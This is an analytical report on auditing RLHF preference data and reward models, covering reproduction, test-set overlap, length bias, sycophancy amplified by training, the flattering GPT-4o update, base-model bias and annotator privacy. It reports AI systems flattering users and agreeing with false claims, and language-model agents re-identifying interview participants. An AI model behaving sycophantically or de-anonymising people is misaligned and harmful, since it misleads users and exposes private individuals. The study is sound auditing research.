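In 2024, a team led by Shengyi Huang published *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, the first open reproduction of the main pattern in OpenAI's 2020 summarization results. (PPO is the reinforcement-learning algorithm OpenAI had used.) The team trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models, and repeated each run with four random seeds. As in the original, larger models made more accurate reward models and wrote better summaries.

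The public data included the posts, both summaries, the annotators' choices, the splits and the name of each summary's source. The source names helped explain why the reward models were less accurate on the validation data. The training comparisons cover 47 pairings of sources and the validation comparisons cover 241, so many of the validation pairings were not in the training data. Without the names, the team might have searched their own code for a mistake.

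They had to work out other details for themselves:

- OpenAI shortened long posts by removing the whole last paragraph instead of cutting off mid-sentence.
- OpenAI's paper gave the wrong formula for the reward model's starting values, and its code showed the right one.
- OpenAI trained its summarizer on a million episodes, but the dataset has only 116,722 posts. Huang's team guessed that OpenAI had reshuffled and reused them eight or nine times.
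- OpenAI probably gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary without a marker at the end, because a reward model learns to give a valid score only at that marker.

Most of this came from OpenAI's public code and one of its trained models, so the data alone would not have been enough.

The new reward models matched the annotators' choices 62.8 per cent of the time at the smallest size, 66.9 at the middle size and 68.9 at the largest. Changing the random seed moved these figures by only a few tenths of a percentage point. GPT-3.5 judged summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter model better than the human-written ones nearly 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI had used human judges, so the reproduction confirms the pattern but not OpenAI's percentages.

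Seeds mattered much more in the reinforcement-learning stage. Two runs with the smallest model ended up producing summaries with the words run together. The reward model scored these highly, but GPT-3.5 preferred them to the human-written summaries less than 20 per cent of the time. A team that ran only one seed might have reported either a success or a failure, depending on the seed.

The reproduction also suggests how to interpret the confidence ratings in OpenAI's file. Huang's team were surprised that their reward models did well on pairs with very low ratings as well as very high ones. The table shows the results for the largest model size.

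| Confidence rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy | 79.5% | 71.8% | 67.4% | 58.9% | 58.1% | 65.5% | 70.4% | 76.5% |

The figures are almost symmetrical around a missing 5, so the scale probably runs from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other. If so, a 1 is as confident as a 9, and the 8 in the car-accident record is a fairly strong preference. A researcher who took the field's name literally and dropped the low ratings would then discard some of the clearest judgments.

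### What has to accompany the data

Huang's team trained on 92,858 comparisons, about 28,000 more than the 64,832 that OpenAI reported. Two teams could therefore follow the same paper and use different data, unless the release lists the exact training rows.

A description of how a dataset was filtered often can't replace a list of the pairs that were kept. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) cut a collection of public datasets from about 378,000 pairs to about 80,000. They ranked most of the pairs using another reward model's scores, after subtracting 0.05 or 0.1 from the scores of responses by weaker models. They kept certain safety examples only if an early version of their own reward model already judged them correctly. Other researchers would need that early version to repeat the last step, but they can train on the same data without it because Liu and colleagues published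 the filtered dataset.

Row order and random seeds matter when researchers compare training methods. Huang's team also trained models with direct preference optimization, using the same comparisons in the same order as for the reward models. These models had lower validation accuracy than the reward models at all three sizes and with all four seeds, so the team could rule out a lucky ordering as the cause.

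With the original reward model's weights, outsiders can compare its scores with a retrained model's on each response. Two reward models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, and outsiders need the original to see which rewards the developer's language model learned from.

The weights of the models that wrote the responses are useful too. During reinforcement learning, a language model drifts away from the kind of text on which the reward model learned to judge. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, correct for this without collecting new labels. They retrain the reward model on the old pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current language model would be likely to write:

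weight = (new probability of chosen × new probability of rejected) / (old probability of chosen × old probability of rejected)

If the current model is three times as likely as the old one to write the chosen response and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the pair counts six times as much in training. Weighting pairs this way beat standard training on OpenAI's summarization task and on a chatbot task. To calculate the old model's probabilities, a researcher has to know which model wrote each response and be able to run it. Researchers can't do this with HelpSteer3-Preference because its rows don't name the models.

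### Overlap with test sets

A reward model can look better than it is if its training data contain the test questions. Skywork's models led RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. RewardBench's maintainers then warned Liu and colleagues that about 5,000 prompts in Skywork's training data might match prompts in the test. Both groups checked for overlap with a script that looks for shared strings of 7 to 13 words.

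| Dataset | Training prompts flagged | RewardBench prompts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork, first version | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork, second version | 445 | 460 |

Most of the overlap with the test prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset of prompts and responses that a Llama model generated. The maintainers suspected that Llama had been trained on the test prompts and reproduced them. A developer who uses model-generated data can therefore train on test prompts without accessing the test set.

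When Liu and colleagues removed the flagged Magpie Ultra pairs and retrained, scores rose slightly, from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger. The overlap had apparently not inflated the original results. One possible reason is that training on a matching prompt with different responses doesn't teach the model which response is labeled better in the test. The small rises could also be chance, since the reward models in Huang's reproduction varied by a few tenths of a point between seeds. Liu and colleagues could check whether the overlap mattered only because both the training data and the test were public.

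Published splits help others avoid testing a reward model on data it was trained on. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) builds its tests from the original validation splits of HelpSteer and a safety dataset, because developers usually leave those rows out of training.

Researchers also need to know which test a reported score came from. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares many public preference datasets on seven benchmarks. A reward model trained on 100,000 Arena votes scored 74.5 on RewardBench and 69.4 on a test of human preferences, while one trained on Infinity-Preference scored 88.1 and 62.8. Someone who retrained one of these models and tested it on a different benchmark from the original could wrongly conclude that the original result did not replicate.

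### Length and formatting

To test for length bias, an auditor asks whether a longer response gets a higher score when its quality is the same. One way is to add length to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(q(A) − q(B) + b × d)

Here q is a response's quality, d is how many hundreds of words longer A is than B, and b is the bias. If b is 0.2, a response 300 words longer than an equally good one wins about 65 per cent of the time, because sigmoid(0.6) is about 0.65.

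But q is unknown. In OpenAI's comparisons, the median chosen summary has 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and the median rejected one has 30. Annotators may have liked length for its own sake, or the longer summaries may have covered more of the post. Huang's team had the same problem with their finished models, which wrote longer summaries after reinforcement learning. When they compared only summaries of similar relative length, the models still beat versions trained on examples alone, so length can't explain the whole improvement. But the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 favored length or better coverage.

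An auditor can separate the effect of quality on annotators' votes from the effect of features like formatting by using a measure of quality other than the vote, such as OpenAI's separate ratings for accuracy and coverage. Annotators' written reasons for their votes would also help. To study the effect of formatting, the auditor also needs the exact text of both responses and a record of how the annotation screen displayed them.

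Exact text can expose much cruder faults. *RM-R1* (2025), a paper on reward models that reason before they judge, reports a flaw in about 30 per cent of the Skywork data, mainly mathematics and coding examples. Every rejected response in the affected data contains a special marker used to format chat messages, and no accepted response does. A reward model could get all those pairs right just by detecting the marker, and it would do equally well on held-out test pairs from the same source. The flaw occurs only in data from one source, Magpie Ultra, which is easy to see if each row is labelled with its source.

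### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether HH-RLHF rewards agreement. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula that predicts the annotator's choice:

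P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a₂₃f₂₃)

Each f is 1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does. Each a is the weight that best fits the annotators' choices. The formula predicted 71.3 per cent of held-back choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, but annotators also favoured truthful responses.

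HH-RLHF's two fields are enough for this audit. But agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong, and the 23 features don't capture whether the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, researchers at Meta therefore used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid. The table shows how often the preferred response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

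| Claims | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The researchers conclude that annotators' preference for agreement is weak and is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This fits the results for valid and invalid claims in HH-RLHF better than those in Arena, where the largest gap in the table is for invalid moral claims. As the stakes for the user went from low to high, the overall gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. A finding about agreement in one dataset therefore can't replace an audit of another.

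### How training amplifies agreement

Reinforcement learning can enlarge a small preference for agreement, just as it could enlarge the effect of strained annotators' votes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this happens. In the simplest case, all agreeing responses get one reward and all correcting responses get another. The same calculation then applies, and training to the theoretical optimum multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β × gap). The gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting, and β is 1/λ, so a larger β pushes harder towards high rewards. Suppose a model accepts a user's false claim 40 per cent of the time, the gap is 0.5 and β is 2. The odds rise by a factor of 2.7, and the model then accepts the claim 64 per cent of the time. A model that was already sure of the facts, and accepted the claim only 1 per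 cent of the time before training, would accept it less than 3 per cent of the time afterwards.

Shapira and colleagues also show that the direction of the gap depends on how strongly people prefer one response as well as how often they prefer it. For each pair with one agreeing and one correcting response, they convert the share of people who prefer agreement, p, into a score gap, ln(p / (1 − p)), as in the condolence messages example. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes people's preferences correctly, the reward favours agreement when the average score gap is positive.

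Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer the agreeing response in each of nine pairs, but only 1 per cent do in the tenth pair. The reward gap is 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.6 for the tenth, which averages to about −0.1, so the reward slightly favours correction. An auditor with only majority labels would count nine wins out of ten for agreement and predict the opposite. This audit therefore needs individual votes, and enough of them to estimate the split in each pair.

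To see how common a harmful gap is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. When they then generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, false agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

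They also give a reason for Schulman's concern about people who judge replies to their own prompts: someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that shares it. They conjecture that this bias is strongest when the annotator wrote the prompt. To test this, researchers would need separate codes for the prompt's author and the annotator, ideally in a dataset where both the author and other people judge replies to the same prompt.

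### Values in the data

An auditor may also want to know which values a dataset teaches. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted human values into seven categories and labelled 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF by hand. They then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on the whole dataset. The classifier was right in 84 per cent of the 500 cases they checked.

| Value | Share of chosen | Share of rejected |
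|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% |

Obi and colleagues warn that models trained on such data may handle questions of justice or well-being poorly because they see so few. That concern about coverage is reasonable, but the audit gives little evidence of which values people's votes rewarded, as opposed to what they talked about. A reward model learns only from differences between the chosen and rejected responses, and here the shares are almost identical in both.

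The method made differences hard to find because the chosen and rejected versions of a conversation are identical up to the last reply. The classifier processed at most 128 tokens, so in longer conversations it may never have reached the part that differed. In OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, Obi and colleagues classified only the first answer in each pair, whether or not the annotator had preferred it. An auditor could instead label the values in each reply separately and use them as features in a formula like Sharma's. HH-RLHF already has the fields for this. The auditor would also need the instructions given to annotators to find out whether they were expressing their own values or following those instructions.

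### Accuracy across groups of annotators

A reward model with good overall accuracy may still predict some people's choices badly. To check for this, an auditor takes votes that the model didn't see in training, groups them by the annotators' backgrounds, and calculates the model's accuracy for each group.

An auditor can interpret a difference in accuracy between groups only if several members of each group judged the same pairs, which shows how often they agree. Suppose the model correctly predicts 70 per cent of one group's votes and 62 per cent of another's. If people in the second group usually split 65–35, 62 per cent is close to the highest accuracy possible for that group. If they usually split 80–20, the model is failing to predict preferences that most of them share.

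Few developers could run this audit on their public training data, since none of the six pure training datasets compared earlier includes annotators' backgrounds. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference data often include timestamps, but that annotator IDs are less dependable. OpenAI ran a similar test when it evaluated InstructGPT's reward model on contractors whose preferences were not in its training data, but it did not group them by background.

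Huang's reproduction shows that overall accuracy can conceal large differences between batches. The smallest reward model was 62.8 per cent accurate overall, but its accuracy was 50.8 per cent on one batch, no better than chance, and 77.1 per cent on another. Even the largest model ranged from 63.4 to 77.1 per cent. The batches may have had different annotators, posts or summaries, but OpenAI documented so little about them that nobody outside the company can say which of these mattered.

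### Bias from the base model

Some of a reward model's biases come from the language model it is built on rather than from the preference labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer trained both on the same preference data.

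Among the ten reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than those built on Gemma did. The Gemma models favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original language models, before any preference training.

They then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two narrowed for roughly the first third of training, then stopped shrinking. In tests with different amounts of data, they needed roughly 100,000 pairs or more to offset the gap. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. The experiments covered only small models and one-word answers, so they don't show how large the effect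 is in a full conversation.

Huang's team used Pythia and OpenAI had used its own models, so even with a perfect copy of the data and procedure, the retrained reward model could have had somewhat different preferences. A release should name the exact base model and, if possible, include it.

### Whether probing the finished model is enough

A developer could reply that outsiders don't need the data if they can probe the reward model directly, by giving it responses they select and comparing the scores. Probing tests the model that does the scoring, and it can reveal a base-model bias that no search of the labels would find. It may be enough for someone deciding whether to use a reward model.

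Sharma and colleagues had access to the private reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 and tested it on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user higher than a brief correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but the persuasive reply still scored higher for almost half of the hardest misconceptions.

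These figures show a bias but not its source. Crowdworkers who judged similar pairs without internet access also did worse on harder misconceptions, so human labels may cause some of the bias. But Claude 2's reward model also learned from AI judgments, and the language model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Better-informed annotators would improve the human labels but not address the other two causes.

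The same doubt applies to the public reward models that favoured agreement on 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. In the theory of Shapira and colleagues, such a bias comes from human preferences, but the theory assumes unlimited data. Christian and colleagues showed that real reward models, which learn from limited data, keep some of their base model's leanings. They could trace these leanings to the base model only by retraining on identical data. Someone who had only probed the finished models might have concluded that one developer's annotators cared more about love and another's about freedom.

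Probing also finds only the faults someone thinks to look for. An auditor would have little reason to test for the chat marker in the Skywork data, because ordinary responses don't contain it, but a simple count of how often each word appears in the chosen and rejected responses would reveal it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Outsiders usually have neither the reward model nor the data for commercial chatbots. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), the model had become "excessively flattering to the point of unreliability". Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that training had put too much weight on short-term preference signals.

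That explanation is plausible and fits the way training amplifies a small gap in reward. But it rests partly on feedback from ChatGPT's users, which outsiders can't examine. They therefore can't tell whether users in general rewarded flattery, whether a small group of frequent voters rewarded it while most people didn't care, or whether the feedback showed only a slight preference that OpenAI's training then exaggerated. OpenAI would need to ask users different questions in the first case, limit the influence of frequent voters in the second, and change the training recipe in the third.

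Users could see the update's flattery, but talking to the model would not show which explanation for it was right. To find out, researchers would need the rated responses, the ratings with dates and a code for each user, and the weight OpenAI gave this feedback compared with its other rewards.

### Fields needed for each audit

The table separates the fields that let an auditor detect a problem from the additional fields that help to find its cause.

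| Audit | To detect the problem | To find its cause |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with a test set | Full prompts, training and test splits | Source of each row |
| Length or formatting | Full text of both responses, choices | Separate quality ratings or written reasons, what annotators saw, source of each row |
| Agreement with the user | Prompts, both responses, choices | Several individual votes per pair, codes for the prompt's author and the annotator, instructions |
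| Values | Prompts, both responses, choices | Instructions, annotators' backgrounds |
| Accuracy across groups | Individual votes, backgrounds, splits, the reward model or its scores | Annotator codes, several votes per pair from each group, batch details |
| Bias from the base model | The reward model's weights | Exact training rows and their order, settings, seeds, the base model |

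## Privacy and consent

Annotators' backgrounds, written reasons and full conversations contain information about people, some of whom never expected strangers to read it. Annotators supply the backgrounds, reasons and votes, while users supply the prompts, which can cover their health, jobs or marriages. In PRISM and HH-RLHF the annotators also wrote the prompts, so one person's consent could cover most of a record. HelpSteer3-Preference took its prompts from other people's ChatGPT conversations, and its annotators couldn't consent for those users. Users also write about patients, colleagues and relatives, whom nobody asked for consent.

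The main danger is re-identification, which means working out who a person in a pseudonymous dataset is. Anyone who identifies an annotator can then read everything filed under that annotator's code.

### How background fields combine

Suppose a project publishes each annotator's age band (five options), gender (three), country (20) and level of education (four). No single answer identifies anyone, but together they make 5 × 3 × 20 × 4 = 1,200 possible descriptions. With 1,500 annotators, that is an average of 1.25 people per description. If the annotators fell into the descriptions at random, each person's chance of having a description to themselves would be:

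chance of being alone = (1 − 1/descriptions)^(annotators − 1)

| Fields published | Descriptions | People per description | Annotators alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, education | 60 | 25 | None |
| The same, with four world regions | 240 | 6.25 | About 3 |
| The same, with 20 countries instead of regions | 1,200 | 1.25 | About 430 |
| The same, with 20 countries and six types of job | 7,200 | 0.21 | About 1,220 |

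Annotators are not spread evenly across demographic groups. A dataset may include hundreds of people from the United States, who share their descriptions with several others, but only one from Iceland, who can be singled out by country alone. The people most at risk of being identified are therefore often those recruited to make the data more representative.

A person can be the only one in a dataset with a particular combination of age, gender and education without being identifiable to everyone who sees the data. In a country with 30 million adults, each combination fits half a million people on average, so a stranger could not tell whose row it is, but a colleague who knows that the person took part could.

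Finer details can identify individuals. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that zip code, birth date and gender together single out 87 per cent of the US population, and a study of mobile-phone records in which four points in time and space were enough to single out 95 per cent of people. The time of a vote is much less revealing without a location, though a co-worker who remembers who was on shift at three in the morning might still identify the person who cast it.

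Votes can in principle identify people too. Researchers matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb using a handful of films per person. The same method would work on preference votes only if annotators had posted similar judgments elsewhere under their own names, which few are likely to have done. A file with votes and annotator codes, but no background information or text written by the annotators, is therefore fairly safe. It is also enough for most of the checks on prolific workers and correlated votes.

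### Free text and linked histories

The text of conversations is often a larger privacy risk than data about people's backgrounds. A user might tell a chatbot that she runs the only dialysis unit on a small island, and mention in another conversation that her son has just started at a school for deaf children on the mainland. Neither conversation contains a name, but a neighbour would recognize her from the first, and a stranger could probably find her from the two together.

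Annotator codes let outsiders count each person's votes, but they also let outsiders link two conversations by the same person. HH-RLHF has no such codes, so the two conversations would be scattered among tens of thousands of others.

Lermen and colleagues measured how well language models can identify someone from a long history of posts. They chose 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, then removed the links and other direct identifiers. A model with web access correctly identified 226 of them, and about nine in ten of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

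Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts to their real names are probably less careful about what they post than people who want to stay anonymous. Most annotators also write far less than regular forum users. The 67 per cent is therefore not an estimate for preference datasets, but it does show that a pseudonym gives little protection once someone has written enough under it.

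### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

On 4 December 2025, Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 creative workers how they used AI. The interviews are conversations between a person and a model, like those in PRISM, though they are not preference data. Anthropic had removed some identifying details, and three studies have tried to work out who took part.

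Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, focused on the 125 scientists. Of these, 24 had mentioned at least one publication, and Li linked six of their interviews to specific works. Some of the works were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee. A jointly written paper only narrows the search to its authors, so Li could not necessarily name all six interviewees. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

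Lermen and colleagues examined transcripts from 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. Their system named 11 of them, but the researchers rejected two of those names because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile, leaving nine. They say they can't fully verify the accuracy of their result or Li's.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, extended the search to every transcript. A first pass gave 124 confident results, but 60 of them only pointed back to Anthropic's own dataset. They then repeated the search and accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. This test shows that the results were stable, but they could still be wrong because a model can make the same mistake three times.

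| Study | Interviews examined | Matches | Share of those examined | Share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned publications | 6, to publications | 25% | 5% of scientists |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9, to people | 27% | 7% of scientists |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43, to people | 3.4% | 3.4% of everyone |

The 3.4 per cent figure is the best guide to a typical participant's risk, which is low. But a participant whose project was unusual enough to find faced a much higher risk and could not easily have known this in advance. The risk can also rise after the interviews are published. Li points out that some interviewees described papers still under review, which will become searchable once journals publish them.

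### Why masking names is not enough

Nobody outside Anthropic knows who the interviewees were, so these studies can't measure how many people a defence would protect. Wen and Li therefore had a language model write 822 artificial interviews, each based on public facts about a real person who had answered questions from the public on Reddit. Human judges given 50 of these and 50 real interviews could not tell which were which.

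The five best setups, each a model with particular settings, named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of the interviews. Three models with downloadable weights did so in 15 to 28 per cent without searching the web, because they had learned about these people in training. On average, a setup confidently and correctly named 51 per cent of the professors but only 6 per cent of the actors, perhaps because a professor's employer, subject and publications are all public and together fit one person. This should concern projects that recruit specialists as annotators, as MultiPref did.

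Wen and Li then edited 143 of the interviews in different ways and tried again with 12 setups.

| Change to the text | Characters changed | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.1% |
| Mask names, places and similar items | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Mask them, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Delete passages that a trained model flagged as identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replace true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

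After masking, which is the usual practice for large releases of conversations, at least one setup still identified 85.3 per cent of the people. Wen and Li drew the 143 interviews only from those that at least one setup had already solved, and everyone in the test had a public profile on the web. The figure is therefore a share of the people whom a model could identify before masking, not of ordinary users.

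Masking fails because most of the identifying information is in ordinary phrases, such as "I run the only dialysis unit on the island," which contains no name to mask. Replacing true details with false ones worked better, but at least one setup still succeeded on 99 of the 143 interviews. Some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Wen and Li gave the editing model a list of true facts about each person, which the publisher of a real dataset would not normally have.

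Telling the attacking model to respect privacy lowered average success further, to 21.6 per cent. A publisher can't use this as a protection, because the attacker writes the model's instructions. False details may also lead an attacker to the wrong person, who is then harmed instead.

Lermen and colleagues withheld their code and data. Wen and Li withheld the artificial interviews and the names behind them, though they are building a service that will let researchers run tests under controlled access. Both decisions seem right, but they prevent outsiders from repeating the work or re-analyzing the main evidence on privacy risk.

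### What the participants had agreed to

Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested that it hide the dataset at least temporarily, explain the risk to participants and ask for their consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the public release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. Anthropic described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified in the dataset's description that the consent covered raw transcripts, but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

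Li doubts that participants understood this. In the interviews with the general workforce, the AI interviewer told people that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Someone who heard that could reasonably have expected an anonymous release. Li's own six matches were all scientists, and Li doesn't show that they heard the same words. But Wen and Li's 43 matches included people from the general workforce, so a model can probably now identify some of the people who were given this reassurance.

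Anthropic has not disclosed the full consent process, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. If the form was as clear as Anthropic says, it permitted the release. The reassurance would still have undermined the form, because participants heard it as they were deciding how much to say.

The advice to leave out identifying information was also hard to follow. The interviewer opened by asking scientists to describe a recent research project from first idea to final result, and its follow-up questions drew out more detail, so a scientist who answered fully had little chance of staying anonymous. Some participants admitted doubting their technical skills, criticized colleagues, or described uses of AI that their employer or a journal might not allow.

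### Coarser backgrounds, separate files and relative times

Merging categories is the simplest way to protect annotators' backgrounds. In the example above, replacing 20 countries with four regions cuts the number of people with a unique description from about 430 to about three. Privacy researchers call a table k-anonymous if every description in it fits at least k people. A developer could keep merging categories until, say, every description fits at least five people.

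Once groups are merged, researchers can no longer compare them. If the file listed only continents, they could not check Meta's finding that people's choices followed similar patterns in five countries. A developer can limit the loss by merging only rare descriptions, for example by combining Iceland with its neighbours but keeping "United States". This preserves most of the data, but claims about small groups are the first to become uncheckable, and those groups are often the reason for collecting people's backgrounds at all.

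Another option is to put annotators' backgrounds in a separate file. This does not protect privacy if both files use the same annotator codes, since anyone can rejoin them. Without shared codes, nobody can connect a background to a vote, so outsiders get no more than Anthropic's anonymous survey of its red-team workers provides. A compromise is to publish vote totals by group for each item, such as 14 to 6 among women and 9 to 11 among men. An auditor can use these to calculate a reward model's accuracy for each group. However, the totals can reveal individual votes when groups are small, such as when only one person over 65 judged an item.

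Times are easier to protect. Instead of "22 November 2023, 14:03", a file can give "day 12, 41 minutes into the session". Outsiders can still find rushed votes, signs of fatigue and the gap between repeated items. The choice of starting point matters:

- If every annotator's clock starts at their own first vote, outsiders can't tell which annotators worked at the same time. In the study of Setswana tweets, that was the best predictor of agreement.
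- If everyone shares one project clock, that analysis still works, but anybody who learns when the project began can restore the real dates.

Either way, outsiders can no longer link votes to events such as a change in the instructions. Releasing the version number of the instructions with each vote would restore the most useful part of that link.

### Editing or removing text

Removing all of the annotators' written comments on their votes would protect their privacy well and leave the dataset usable for training. It would also remove evidence that exposes some faults, such as the written critiques that revealed the scoring bug in UltraFeedback. A checklist of reasons, like MultiPref's, keeps part of that evidence and reveals almost nothing about the annotator.

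Outsiders need the prompts and responses to retrain a reward model or carry out most audits. A developer can leave out whole conversations that look like privacy risks, but the dataset will then have fewer questions about illness, work and family. A reward model trained on it would have fewer examples on the subjects where a bad answer can do the most damage.

When a publisher edits a conversation to protect a user's privacy, the annotators' preferences may no longer fit, because they judged the original text. Suppose a user says she is 81 and asks whether she can take two medicines together, and the annotator prefers the more cautious answer. If the publisher changes 81 to 34, that answer may look needlessly cautious, and a reward model trained on the edited data would learn to favour needless caution. The publisher also has to edit the responses, since models tend to repeat what users tell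 them.

Paraphrasing text to protect privacy changes its length, formatting and spelling, which auditors study as possible sources of bias. It also prevents researchers from calculating how likely the model was to write the original response. If a publisher must edit the text, it should mark the edited rows so that researchers can repeat an analysis without them.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy takes a mathematical approach. A method of releasing data is differentially private if changing one person's data barely alters the chance of any particular result:

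P(result) ≤ e^ε × P(same result after changing one person's data)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. When ε is 1, including one person's data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

A project can meet this condition for a single vote between two responses by flipping the vote at random with probability 1 / (1 + e^ε), which is 27 per cent when ε is 1. Nobody can then be sure how an annotator voted. A true split of 60 to 40 would appear in the file as roughly 55 to 45. Researchers who know the flipping rate can estimate the true split, but they need almost five times as many votes for the same precision.

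That protects one vote, but an annotator may cast dozens. To give the same protection to the whole record of someone with 20 votes, the project has to assign each vote a twentieth of the total ε, or 0.05. It would then flip each vote with a probability of 48.75 per cent, which would make the released votes almost random.

Differential privacy works well for publishing summary results by group but poorly for publishing individual votes. If 1,000 annotators cast one vote each and the developer reports only how many preferred the new model, adding random noise of one or two votes to the total is typically enough to protect each annotator's vote.

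Lermen and colleagues note that k-anonymity and differential privacy were designed for structured databases, and argue that neither accounts for attacks on free text. That is true of k-anonymity, which protects only the columns someone thought to include. Differential privacy holds against any attacker, but there is no simple way to add noise to a conversation without changing it so much that the annotators' votes no longer apply.

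### What annotators should be told

No remedy removes the risk completely, so annotators need to know about it before they begin. "We may share anonymized data with researchers" is too vague for a public release. A useful notice would cover:

- which fields will be public, including comments and the code that links a person's votes
- that anyone may copy the file and train models on it, and that nobody can recall the copies
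- that AI tools may be able to work out who wrote something even without a name
- what kinds of detail to leave out, with examples from the task itself
- how to withdraw, and by what date.

Annotators should also be able to agree to some of these uses and refuse others. Someone might agree to release their votes but not their comments or religion. Refusals leave gaps in the data, and the people who refuse may differ from those who agree. If the file marks a refused field as "withheld" instead of leaving it blank, outsiders can at least count the refusals and compare how the two groups voted.

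Annotators' consent doesn't cover the users whose conversations they rate. A project that wants to publish real conversations has to ask those users separately. It can instead have annotators write the prompts, but they may then favor replies that agree with their own opinions.

### Withdrawal and fixed versions

A worker who agrees to publication may later change their mind, but re-analysis depends on everyone using the same file. If one of the 20 workers who produced about 80 per cent of HH-RLHF asked Anthropic to remove their work, the dataset might lose around 4 per cent of its data, and published results would no longer match it exactly.

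A waiting period before publication partly solves the problem of annotators withdrawing, because until then the only loss is their data. After publication, a developer can remove an annotator's data from the next version and stop distributing the old one, but can't remove it from copies that others have downloaded or models they have trained. Developers should explain this plainly to annotators at the start. They should also report how many rows were removed from each version, so that researchers can tell a withdrawal from an error in their own work.

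Letting people withdraw their data also conflicts with some ways of protecting their privacy. To find a person's rows, the developer must keep the key that connects names to codes. Destroying the key protects everyone better if the data leaks, but it makes withdrawal impossible. ChatGPT users face the same conflict. According to OpenAI's help page on consumer data, the company deletes cleared chats within 30 days unless it has already removed identifying details and separated the chats from the user's account. Deleting a chat after that may remove it from the user's history but not from OpenAI's data.

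### Pay and ethics review

Pay affects how freely people consent. Someone who depends on annotation work may accept terms they would otherwise refuse, particularly if refusing means losing the job. Developers can reduce this pressure by paying for completed work whether or not the person agrees to publication. Wen and Li paid the people who judged their interviews $5 for about half an hour, in line with the recruitment platform's recommendation, while Meta's annotators for Community Alignment earned at least $28 an hour. A release should state the pay rate and how long the work typically took.

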